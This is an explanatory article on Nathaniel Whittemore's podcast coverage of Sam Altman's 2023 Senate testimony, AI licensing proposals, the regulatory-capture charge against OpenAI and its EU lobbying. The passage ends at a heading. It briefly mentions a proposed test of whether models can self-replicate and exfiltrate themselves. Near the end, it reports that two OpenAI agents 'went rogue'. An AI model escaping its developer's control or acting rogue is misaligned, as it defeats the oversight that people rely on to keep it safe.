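# Nathaniel Whittemore on Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony and the AI extinction statement

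## Whittemore's podcast and what Altman told the Senate

Nathaniel Whittemore hosts *The AI Daily Brief*, a podcast of news and analysis about artificial intelligence, which he launched in April 2023 as *The AI Breakdown*. The next month, two events brought the dangers of AI into mainstream American politics. On 16 May, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which Altman signed.

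Much of the argument that followed was about licensing, which would require developers to get government permission to build or release AI above a set capability and let the government withdraw that permission. Opponents suspected regulatory capture by frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Regulatory capture is when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, for example by keeping out competitors. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Whittemore often writes "x-risk", short for the broader term existential risk.

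### From crypto to AI

Whittemore came to AI from cryptocurrency. The interview podcast Modern CTO introduces him as host of *The Breakdown*, "the world's biggest daily crypto" podcast. His AI podcast, originally named after that show, began on 4 April 2023, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the company's most powerful model.

Whittemore's description of *The AI Breakdown* promised to cover new creative tools, the disruption of work and industries, and the questions of "advanced general intelligence, alignment and x-risk". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and x-risk is existential risk, which includes human extinction. The tools he listed included image generators and AutoGPT, an open-source program that lets a language model take a string of actions by itself. His current description of *The AI Daily Brief* omits AutoGPT but keeps the rest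 almost word for word.

Whittemore changed the podcast's name sometime in 2024. An episode about the robocall that faked President Biden's voice in New Hampshire that January still used the old title, while Every's *How a Top Podcaster Rides the AI Wave* (2024), a profile from the end of July, uses the new one. Some directories list both, as in Whittemore's *The AI Daily Brief (Formerly The AI Breakdown)*. By the time of the profile, he had made more than 300 episodes, was producing two daily podcasts, and had founded Superintelligent, a company that teaches people to use AI tools through video tutorials.

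### Which parts of the show carry his opinion

In 2023 Whittemore covered the day's smaller stories in a short news segment, the Brief, and kept the main discussion for a single subject. The Brief is mostly reporting, so including a story there usually means little more than that he thought it newsworthy. He makes his arguments in the main discussion, but he also quotes other people there, and a striking line may be theirs.

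The podcast kept this division after its name changed. The 1 September 2026 episode of *The AI Daily Brief* is about a workspace that people share with AI agents. Whittemore's notes for it use "NLW argues" to introduce the claim that collaborative agents are the next big shift in how people use AI at work. NLW are his initials, so claims introduced this way can safely be attributed to him. The notes then list four unrelated stories after the words "In the headlines", without giving a view on any of them.

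Whittemore's weekend episodes differ from his weekday ones. In a weekly recap, he goes back over the biggest stories of the past few days. On 20 April 2025, for instance, he covered new OpenAI models and a possible American ban on the Chinese company DeepSeek. A recap shows what he thought mattered that week. In other weekend episodes he reads aloud an essay by someone else, and only his own remarks around it are evidence of what he believes. He may well have picked the essay because he disagreed with it, or because listeners were arguing about it. Some of his episode titles are questions, which don't show what he believes either.

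### The hearing

Altman appeared before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, with Josh Hawley of Missouri as its senior Republican. The session began at 10 a.m. and ran nearly three hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023). Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and chair of its AI ethics board, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. Marcus had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic of current AI. That spring he had joined the call for a six-month pause in developing more powerful models, according to O'Brien's *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* (2023).

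Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording of a clone of his voice, trained on his floor speeches, reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he calls the session the first in a series meant to write the rules of AI. Senators of both parties said that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and should not repeat the mistake.

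The mood was unusually warm for a technology executive's visit to Congress. O'Brien reported that Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before. Blumenthal thanked him for being "very constructive" about the technology's pitfalls. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, called the day historic and said he could not remember large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". Cory Booker called it one of the best hearings he had attended that Congress.

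Some senators were tougher on Altman. Marsha Blackburn pressed him on whether OpenAI had trained a music model on Garth Brooks songs and how it would pay artists. Amy Klobuchar described asking ChatGPT for a tweet about a polling place in Minnesota and getting a made-up address. Jon Ossoff warned him that the subcommittee would "look very harshly" on technology that harms children. But nobody treated Altman as an adversary, and Lindsey Graham directed the roughest questioning of the morning at IBM.

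Early in the hearing, Blumenthal read out an old line of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. When pressed, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways. He did not mention extinction in that reply, but two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement that did.

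### Altman's answer to Senator Kennedy

Altman had already suggested in his opening statement that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. He gave the fullest version of this proposal in reply to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, that they may rush to regulate it anyway and do damage, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology, on purpose or by accident, to kill everyone. He then asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three reforms they would make as king or queen for a day.

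Altman's reply in the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript has three parts. He would begin with "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could revoke licences and would ensure that developers complied with safety standards. Shortly before, Graham had compared AI to nuclear power plants, which need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether a company would behave better if it "could actually be taken out of business". Altman agreed that an agency should clearly have the power to revoke licences.

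Next he would write safety standards built around tests for dangerous capabilities. His example was a test of whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. A model would have to pass specific tests before anyone could deploy it. He tied this part of the plan to Kennedy's third assumption.

Finally, he would require independent audits. Experts from outside the company and the agency would also check whether a model met stated safety thresholds and stated levels of performance on particular questions.

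Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman replied, "I love my current job," to laughter, and offered to send recommendations for qualified people. When asked about money, he said he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance.

Altman added some detail to this short proposal in his answers to other senators. Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could design a licensing scheme for something so vast. Altman told her that he wanted licences for the approach to artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most intellectual work, rather than for what models could do at the time. He said that reaching it might take a long while. He also wanted rules that applied beyond the United States, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He argued that American power over the chip supply chain made international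 standards more workable than they sounded.

Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he and three other technology executives urged another Senate committee to take a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called this a notable shift in posture for some of the executives.

### Small companies and open-source models

Ossoff asked what exactly a law would cover. Altman first said that it should not stop innovation by smaller companies, by researchers working at a smaller scale, or in open-source models. In 2023, people loosely used "open-source" for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download and run. Altman said some rules might still apply to smaller-scale and open-source work, but intense licensing would start only above a certain threshold.

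Altman offered two ways to decide which models should need a licence. The easier one was to set a threshold for compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Regulators would have to adjust the threshold over time, for instance lowering it as better algorithms got more out of the same hardware. He preferred to list capabilities and require a licence for any model that had them. When Ossoff pushed for examples, Altman named the ability to persuade or manipulate people and the ability to help create new biological agents.

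A regulator can check compute before training starts, but compute is only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do. Capabilities are closer to the danger, but nobody can test for them until the model exists, which is a problem because Altman had proposed licensing development as well as release. Earlier that morning he had told Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election a year away. Read strictly, his example of a persuasion threshold might therefore have covered systems already on the market, which he told Hirono he did not have in mind. He was speaking off the cuff, as he acknowledged at the time.

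The exemption also depends on what a model can do, regardless of who made it, so a startup or an open-source project that crossed the line would need a licence. Altman did not expect many to get there soon. He told the senators that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train and deploy the largest language models, including OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023). When Booker worried about so few companies holding so much power, Altman saw "benefits and danger" in it. The benefit was that regulators would have fewer leading developers to watch. Marcus, asked the same thing, warned of a technocracy combined with an oligarchy, in which a few companies shape what people believe using data that no outsider can inspect.

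### Where Marcus and Montgomery differed

Marcus wanted more government involvement than Altman did, and wanted it sooner. He said "absolutely" when Graham asked whether he agreed with Altman about an agency, and suggested a Cabinet-level organisation in the United States together with an international one. He first proposed to Kennedy a safety review before wide deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new drugs. A company would have to make the case that its product's benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it. The review would apply to products with wide reach, which would have included ChatGPT as it stood. If a company is going to introduce something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and public money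 for research into making AI safe and trustworthy.

This reflected a disagreement about which dangers mattered most and whether the companies deserved trust. Marcus thought artificial general intelligence was not close and said it might be fifty years away. He talked about harms from systems already in use, such as false accusations, bad medical advice and large-scale political lying. Sitting next to Altman, he quoted OpenAI's founding promise to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said the company was now largely beholden to Microsoft. He complained that outsiders did not know what data OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on. Altman had endorsed independent audits, but the three reforms he gave Kennedy did not include disclosing training data.

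Montgomery's disagreement was more basic, since she did not think regulation should target the technology itself. IBM wanted what she called precision regulation, with rules for particular uses of AI that get stricter as the risk to people rises. Companies would tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, they would also have to carry out impact assessments showing how their systems did on tests for bias, and attest that they had done so. She said this was close to the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. Under such a scheme, a general model would not need permission just because it was powerful. Hirono identified a weakness in this approach. The same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so it is hard to classify by use in advance.

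Montgomery became more open to a new agency as the morning went on. She told Graham that she did not think the country needed one, because existing regulators could act in their own fields, and he cut in, "So, IBM says we don't need an agency. Interesting." She partly accepted the idea of licences, saying "some of them, potentially, yes". Under questioning from Chris Coons, she then agreed that the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers. When Booker later asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor AI, she answered, "Oh, absolutely."

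## Whittemore's seven conclusions from the hearing

Whittemore watched the whole hearing and published a newsletter and an episode about it the same day. The newsletter, The AI Breakdown's *7 Takeaways from Today's Senate AI Hearing*, lists seven conclusions with a sentence or so on each. Most are about the senators, with little on what he thought the law should be. They are in his own words, and readers can check them against the official transcript.

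### Social media and Section 230

Whittemore's first conclusion was that the senators used social media as their reference point for everything, "even when the comparison isn't apt". Nine of the thirteen senators who spoke mentioned social media by name.

Altman made the same objection at the hearing. When Klobuchar asked him about false information on polling places, he said the frame was tempting, "but this is not social media". He described ChatGPT as a "single-player experience", in which one person asks for text and can check it, change it or throw it away. Hawley worried that models trained on personal data would intensify the competition for people's attention. Altman replied that OpenAI did not sell advertising and was so short of chips that it would rather people used its products less. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, complained that social media companies had spent too little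 on moderating content in languages other than English. Altman and Montgomery answered mainly by talking about the languages their models could handle. Last Week in AI's *Decoding the Discussion*, an analysis from the following month, pointed out the mismatch.

The comparison was still better than Whittemore acknowledged. Altman conceded to Klobuchar that false text written with ChatGPT would spread through social media. When Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever run ads, he said, "I wouldn't say never." Whittemore also overstated how much the senators relied on the comparison. Hawley asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb, Booker talked about cars and how several federal agencies regulate them, and Peter Welch of Vermont brought up railroads and Wall Street.

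Whittemore next wrote that Section 230 "haunts" the senators. This part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 "shields websites from liability for third-party content" (Jurecic, Perault and colleagues, 2023, *Cox and Wyden on Section 230 and Generative AI*). If someone posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but generally not the network. Whittemore wrote that the senators thought this immunity was a huge mistake that had left them hamstrung. He added that internet freedom advocates consider the immunity hugely important, but he didn't say which side he was on.

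The transcript supports him here. Six senators named Section 230 and none of them defended it. Graham described a mother who complains three times that someone is using an app to bully her child. The company never replies, the child commits suicide, and the mother cannot sue. He asked the witnesses whether they agreed that "we don't want to do that again", and Altman said yes. Altman also told him that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230's protection. Marcus said that reproducing content is fundamentally different from generating it. A chatbot writes its own text, so its developer is less able to claim to be passing on someone else's words.

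Hawley wanted to go further and give people harmed by AI a federal right to sue its developers. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He and Blumenthal later introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which did not become law. *The Future is Here*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the act the first bipartisan Senate bill to put safeguards around AI development.

### How much the senators knew

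Whittemore saw a huge range of knowledge among the senators. Some reminded him of "your oldest relative typing one finger at a time", while others asked about Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. Developers write a set of principles, and the model learns by criticising and revising its own answers in light of them. This reduces the need for people to label large numbers of harmful examples.

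Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked whether giving a model principles would work better than training it to avoid every kind of harmful content. Altman said giving models values up front was extremely important, and added that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, was another way to do it. Last Week in AI judged that Coons knew more than the other senators about how companies train these systems.

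Poorly informed remarks are harder to find in the transcript. Blumenthal asked Marcus how soon self-aware AI would be practical, and Marcus said he had no idea. Hawley's remarks included both kinds. He quoted a month-old paper on using language models to predict public opinion, but later said that technology leaders had written a letter calling for a six-month moratorium on "any further AI development". Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him, saying it covered only systems like a future GPT-5. Senators' staff often help with their questions, so a well-informed question isn't strong evidence of what the senator understands.

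### What worried them most

Whittemore wrote that the senators were more concerned about misinformation and election tampering than about jobs or existential risk. Six of the thirteen senators raised misinformation or elections as a danger: Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar, Coons, Hirono and Welch. Blumenthal and Hawley also warned of job losses. Only Kennedy asked about AI killing everyone, in the hypothetical he put to the witnesses.

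The six had different concerns. Hawley asked what would happen when campaigns or foreign governments could predict voters' opinions and adjust their messages to match. Hirono brought up a viral AI-generated picture of police arresting Donald Trump and asked whether OpenAI would consider it harmful. Welch said disinformation was in many ways the biggest threat because it goes to the core of people's capacity to govern themselves.

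Whittemore's ranking of jobs is less secure. Blumenthal called huge job losses "perhaps the biggest nightmare", and Hawley put jobs first when he listed the harms of AI near the end. They led the subcommittee, so their concerns carried more weight than a count of senators suggests. A looser count would also include Blackburn's concern for songwriters' incomes and Klobuchar's for local newspapers.

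Whittemore's conclusion about extinction was clearly right. Late in the session, Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks. He thought that was appropriate but wanted them to discuss more capable systems too.

Whittemore blamed this order of concerns partly on the social media frame and partly on "the state of partisan discourse in D.C." The second explanation has some merit, since each party brought its own grievance. Hawley talked about Google's search rankings swaying undecided voters, and Klobuchar about Russian interference. But there were also simpler reasons. A presidential election was eighteen months away, and Klobuchar chaired the committee that handles election bills. The witnesses also encouraged the senators. Marcus warned in his opening statement of persuasive lies "at a scale humanity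 has never seen before".

Whittemore's list leaves out several subjects that took up much of the morning, including privacy, copyright, children's safety and the power of large companies. Last Week in AI also found that election security was the main focus, and complained that only a few speakers mentioned algorithmic bias.

### Interest in a new agency

Whittemore saw "serious momentum" for a new agency to regulate AI and was surprised by how bipartisan the interest was. He asked whether the senators' interest was "maybe" partly "a way to feel like they're doing something" when they were unsure what to do.

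Four senators spoke in favour of an agency, and Graham was the only Republican among them. Welch said he had concluded that "we absolutely have to have an agency", Durbin hoped the country would create one, and Booker urged Montgomery to accept the idea. Of the other Republicans, Blackburn did not discuss an agency and Kennedy asked for proposals without endorsing any. When Marcus suggested a safety review before release, Kennedy called the idea a good one but added, "I'm not sure I agree with it."

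The two senators leading the subcommittee had doubts about a new agency. Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had enough money and scientific expertise. He conceded at the end that Congress's slowness might be a reason to have one. So the idea had momentum, but the claim that its support was bipartisan depended heavily on Graham.

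Whittemore's suspicion fits Graham better than Welch. Graham was certain that developers should need a licence but never said what they would have to show to get one. Welch had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before, and he said he wanted one because Congress cannot keep up with the speed of technology. If that is right, not knowing what the rules should be is a reasonable argument for an agency, because someone with more expertise will have to keep rewriting them. But Marcus shared some of Whittemore's worry and warned the senators against a regulator that would "make it appear as if we are doing something" while nothing really happened.

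### Agreement on AI's importance, but not on what to do

Whittemore next concluded that "NO ONE" was sceptical of AI's power to transform society. He found it remarkable that the conversation began from the assumption that AI was as big a deal as people claimed. Hawley said it could be one of the most significant technological innovations in human history, and Graham called it "the most transformative technology maybe ever".

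Padilla came closest to playing down AI, reminding viewers that it was not new and that their phones already used it to correct spelling. Marcus complained of media hype about artificial general intelligence but still called AI one of the most world-changing technologies ever. Whittemore's observation is accurate, but the hearing was a weak test of opinion because all three witnesses worked on AI and the subcommittee had invited no one who expected it to be an ordinary technology.

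Whittemore's last conclusion was that there was "no clear starting point for regulation". He thought the senators agreed on little except that they needed to do something. Graham would have started with licences and Hawley with lawsuits. Klobuchar had a bill on political advertisements, and Blackburn wanted a national privacy law.

Blumenthal tried to find common ground by proposing three principles: transparency, accountability and limits on use. All the witnesses accepted them, but they were too general to settle much. Marcus replied that everyone already wanted transparency and that the question was how to enforce it. Blumenthal himself said the hearing had raised the hard questions "very successfully but not answered" them.

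### What Congress did next

Whittemore returned to the subject on 14 September 2023, in an episode about a closed meeting that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had held the day before. About twenty technology executives and civil society leaders attended, including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. More than 60 senators came to listen, according to Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023).

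When Schumer asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, they all raised their hands. But Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, reported little consensus on what the regulation would look like. Whittemore had described much the same position in May. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought Congress could pass AI legislation within a year, but Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who led the meeting with Schumer, warned that it was not ready.

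The participants discussed whether to create a new federal agency or rely on existing ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *September 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023). Musk left thinking a new agency was likely. Schumer said only that it was "one of the biggest questions we have to answer". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the licences that other companies favoured.

Hawley and Blumenthal had doubts, but since May they had proposed an oversight authority that would audit high-risk AI systems before licensing them, so the momentum Whittemore had noticed was real. The most extreme risks also got more attention than they had in May. Jalonick and O'Brien reported that Musk and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had raised existential risk, and Schumer afterwards mentioned the "doomsday scenarios" people had discussed.

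Hawley stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the industry, said the people in the room had a combined net worth of $550 billion. She found it hard to see how they could represent the public.

In May 2024 a group of senators led by Schumer published a roadmap for AI legislation. Whittemore, in *Senators Debut a New US AI Roadmap*, described it as "innovation-forward, China-threat focused" and noted that it made many people unhappy, particularly those concerned with AI safety. At the 2023 hearing, by contrast, senators had talked mostly about avoiding harm.

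As of December 2026, Congress has not created a new agency to license or regulate AI. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on an AI bill of theirs. Whittemore's remark about the lack of a starting point has therefore held up better than his remark about momentum, although he never predicted that the agency would be created.

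A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Two of its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, then backed the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements for the largest developers as published descriptions of their models, plans for managing risk, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. The list includes the independent audits Altman asked for in 2023, but not a licence.

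## Licensing and the charge of regulatory capture

Whittemore ended his AI Breakdown newsletter about the hearing by noting that there had been "a LOT of kerfuffle" over Altman's call for licences. He introduced one reaction as "a pretty common take" and promised to discuss the subject soon, but didn't say whether he agreed.

Whittemore returned to the question of regulatory capture on 20 May in a weekly recap titled "Are OpenAI Trying for Regulatory Capture?" The recap also covered a letter to the Senate from Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI defended open-source models on the grounds that outsiders can inspect them and that they stop a few firms from controlling the technology. It released open models itself, so it, like OpenAI, had a commercial interest in the outcome. The notes for the recap include the question in the title but no answer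 to it.

The newsletter had also reported that Together, a company developing open models, had raised $20 million, and that OpenAI planned to release an open-source model, according to The Information. Whittemore wrote that OpenAI "apparently kinda sorta agrees with that leaked Google memo". In the memo, leaked earlier that month, a Google researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source developers. If the researcher was right, OpenAI stood to gain from any rule that slowed those developers.

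### How licences could protect the leader

The argument starts with the fixed costs of a licence. A developer of any size has to pay for tests, audits, lawyers and staff to deal with the agency. If these costs came to $10 million a year, a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 1% of it on compliance, while a startup with $5 million in revenue could not pay. Delays also hurt newcomers more, because an established company can keep selling its older models while it waits for approval.

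Fortune (2023) explained in a newsletter on the day of the hearing that open-source developers would also find it hard to put robust limits on how people use their models, and that they cannot stop anyone from modifying the code and removing the safeguards. If a licence required developers to maintain such controls, an open-source project might be unable to comply however much money it had.

These developers were also a serious commercial threat. Fortune described them as remarkably good at matching the performance of proprietary models with smaller ones that were cheaper to train and free to download. If licensing drove them out, some of their users would have to buy from a licensed company instead, and the leading company would gain customers without improving its product.

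The charge against OpenAI also includes a claim about motive, that Altman proposed licences because they would have these effects. This is much harder to establish than the effects themselves. Fortune asserted that Altman and other sellers of proprietary models knew licences would hurt open source. But someone can know that a policy will hurt competitors and still support it for another reason. When Senator Welch questioned him, Altman himself had said that large, wealthy companies might design rules that only they could meet, and that this would be undesirable.

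### Who made the charge

The accusation spread quickly. On 19 May the four technology investors who host the podcast *All-In* discussed Altman's testimony in an episode called *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators* (2023). Its list of topics includes the "regulatory capture angle" and whether open-source AI was viable. One host, David Sacks, later became the White House's AI adviser and made the same charge against Anthropic.

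In *On Regulating AI*, a blog post from the same day, Rickard (2023) treated capture as one of several possible explanations. He noted that almost every large technology company had tried it at some point, including AT&T, IBM and Microsoft. In his view, OpenAI was ahead, and barriers to entry might help it profit from its lead. But he also considered that Altman might be sincerely worried about an existential threat and might understand better than lawmakers where the technology was going.

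By 27 May the suspicion had appeared in the business press, in The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023). Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute instead criticised hypocrisy, telling the *New York Times* that it was ironic to hear concern about harm from people who were "rapidly releasing into commercial use" the system responsible for it. That criticism would apply even if licences did nothing for OpenAI's market position.

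Marcus had also made a version of this argument to the senators, though he wanted an agency himself. He warned that regulation could keep out small companies by imposing burdens that only big ones could handle.

### Replies to the charge

Altman's main defence was the capability threshold, which would exempt most startups and open-source projects. OpenAI repeated the idea later in May in a proposal on governing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The proposal suggested an international body to inspect and audit systems above a threshold, while leaving open-source developers free to build less advanced models, according to a summary in PulseAugur's *OpenAI proposes superintelligence governance, international oversight*.

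Exempting models below a threshold answers the claim that licences would crush small developers in general, but it works less well for those catching up. Suppose the threshold sits just above the best current models. An open-source project a year behind is exempt today but needs a licence a year from now, about when it becomes a serious competitor. Altman also said that regulators might lower a compute threshold as algorithms improved, which would mean smaller training runs needed a licence too. The exemption would therefore protect small developers only while they stayed well behind the leader.

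The other reply is that a self-interested proposal can still be a good one. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the case for testing it before release would be the same whether or not testing also benefited OpenAI. If an open-source developer could not prevent that use, its inability to comply would be a reason for the rule as well as a drawback of it. The critics would need to show that the danger was too small or remote to justify the loss of competition, or that another rule would address it with less harm to competitors.

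This reply is stronger because people with less to gain also supported strict regulation. Marcus, who did not run a frontier lab, wanted stricter rules than Altman did. IBM was larger than OpenAI and could easily have paid for a licence, but its chief executive opposed licensing that September. Size alone therefore doesn't predict which companies will support licensing. A company that sells access to the most capable models has more reason to support it than one that earns its money elsewhere.

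The argument about effects seems sound to me, though how much damage licences would do depends on details that Altman never settled. The claim about his motives was mostly inference in May 2023. In June, journalists obtained documents about OpenAI's private lobbying.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

For the *TIME* investigation *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used records that the European Commission released under freedom of information rules. The records concerned the AI Act, which the European Union was then drafting. The Act would sort AI systems by risk and set strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight for "high risk" systems.

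Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the official record, they worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high risk. In a seven-page white paper sent to officials that September, the company argued that GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's models, "is not a high-risk system" by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Microsoft and Google had similarly argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that applied AI to a high-risk use, not on those that built the general model.

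The white paper also had more specific requests:

- OpenAI wanted to drop an amendment that would have made a system high risk if it generated text or images that people could mistake for human work. It said rules on labelling AI content would be enough.
- It wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person would then check.
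- It wanted to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.

OpenAI got much of this. The version the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment and the earlier wording that treated general-purpose AI as inherently high risk. It put "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, in a separate category with fewer duties. These included assessing risks, preventing illegal content and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. A spokesperson told Perrigo that OpenAI had supported the new category.

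Critics saw hypocrisy because Altman had spent the previous month travelling the world and calling for regulation. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, said OpenAI had used talk of public benefit to hide a financial interest in weaker rules. The white paper described OpenAI's safety practices at length and called them industry-leading, but Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, said of the company that "they say no" when someone proposes making such practices a legal minimum.

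Altman's conduct had added to the suspicion. In May he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat. OpenAI replied to *TIME* that policymakers had asked for its views in 2022 and that it continued to support the goal of safe AI.

### Why Whittemore was unimpressed

Whittemore responded the same day, 20 June, with an episode called "The Faux Outrage Around OpenAI's EU Lobbying", in which he said the report was not a smoking gun. This is his clearest known position on the charge against OpenAI. He rejected one piece of evidence for hypocrisy, which leaves open whether licences were a good idea or would have helped OpenAI.

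Perrigo's article gives that verdict a fair amount of support. The white paper was written eight months before the Senate testimony and dealt with a different kind of rule. OpenAI objected in Brussels to strict duties for general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, while Altman asked in Washington for licences for much more capable models, and the two positions are consistent. Companies also routinely comment on draft laws, and some of OpenAI's points were reasonable on their face, since a program that drafts a job description, for example, does less harm than one that decides who gets the job.

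The lobbying is also hard to reconcile with the theory that OpenAI wanted regulation as a barrier to entry. OpenAI asked for lighter duties, even though strict duties on every general-purpose model would have imposed fixed costs that small competitors struggle to pay.

Still, I think the documents matter more than "faux outrage" suggests. OpenAI said it was worried that the law would cover "all our general purpose AI systems" by default, so its objection wasn't limited to weak models. Regulatory capture can also mean lighter rules, as when a firm wins an exemption for its own products. The documents don't prove that OpenAI caused the changes, since Microsoft and Google wanted similar ones, but they show that it pressed for lighter duties on its existing products while Altman's public proposals concerned future ones.

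OpenAI's later lobbying in Europe followed a similar pattern. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, found that OpenAI and four larger technology companies had shaped the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the Act. According to Tech Policy Press, the companies' influence weakened the code on copyright and discrimination.

### The July agreements

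In July 2023 Whittemore made episodes about two more cases of frontier labs helping to set the terms of their own oversight. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The commitments included testing models before release, with outside experts taking part. Five days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared safety practices for the most capable models.

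Neither created a licence, so neither could keep a competitor off the market. They are relevant to a milder charge, that companies which write the first standards gain an advantage if a government later makes those standards compulsory. Whittemore's choice of subjects shows that he was following the labs' role in making the rules, but it is not evidence that he accepted this argument.

### Altman's reversal

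By March 2025, when companies were advising the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI had stopped asking for licences and was arguing for less regulation. One would expect it to have kept asking if it had wanted licences as a barrier to competitors. Whittemore covered the submissions in The AI Daily Brief's *What the AI Action Plan for the USA Should Be*. In his notes, he contrasts OpenAI's push for "reduced regulation" with Anthropic's call for rigorous national security testing, but does not judge the change since 2023.

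Altman returned to Congress on 8 May 2025, for the first time since the 2023 hearing. The subject was now the race with China. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. Altman said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set AI standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Tech Policy Press reported that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

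The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, shared an account by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that compared this with Altman's 2023 proposal. The post's main guess about what had changed was that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with "the vibes", which had changed greatly in two years. The AI Now Institute was harsher, complaining that Altman had gone from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against "a minor safety provision" in fifteen months. The timing suggests it meant SB 1047, a California bill on safety plans for the largest models, which OpenAI opposed in August 2024.

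The reversal weakens both simple explanations from May 2023. A company determined to build a regulatory barrier would not normally call that barrier disastrous two years later, and someone who believed that powerful models needed government permission had more reason to say so in 2025, when the models were much stronger. Altman may simply have asked for what seemed achievable and useful to OpenAI at the time, which would be self-interested but less calculating than the critics had described.

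By July 2026 Altman had changed his position again and told lawmakers that he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). OpenAI had changed its approach after two of its AI agents went rogue.

### The charge moves to Anthropic

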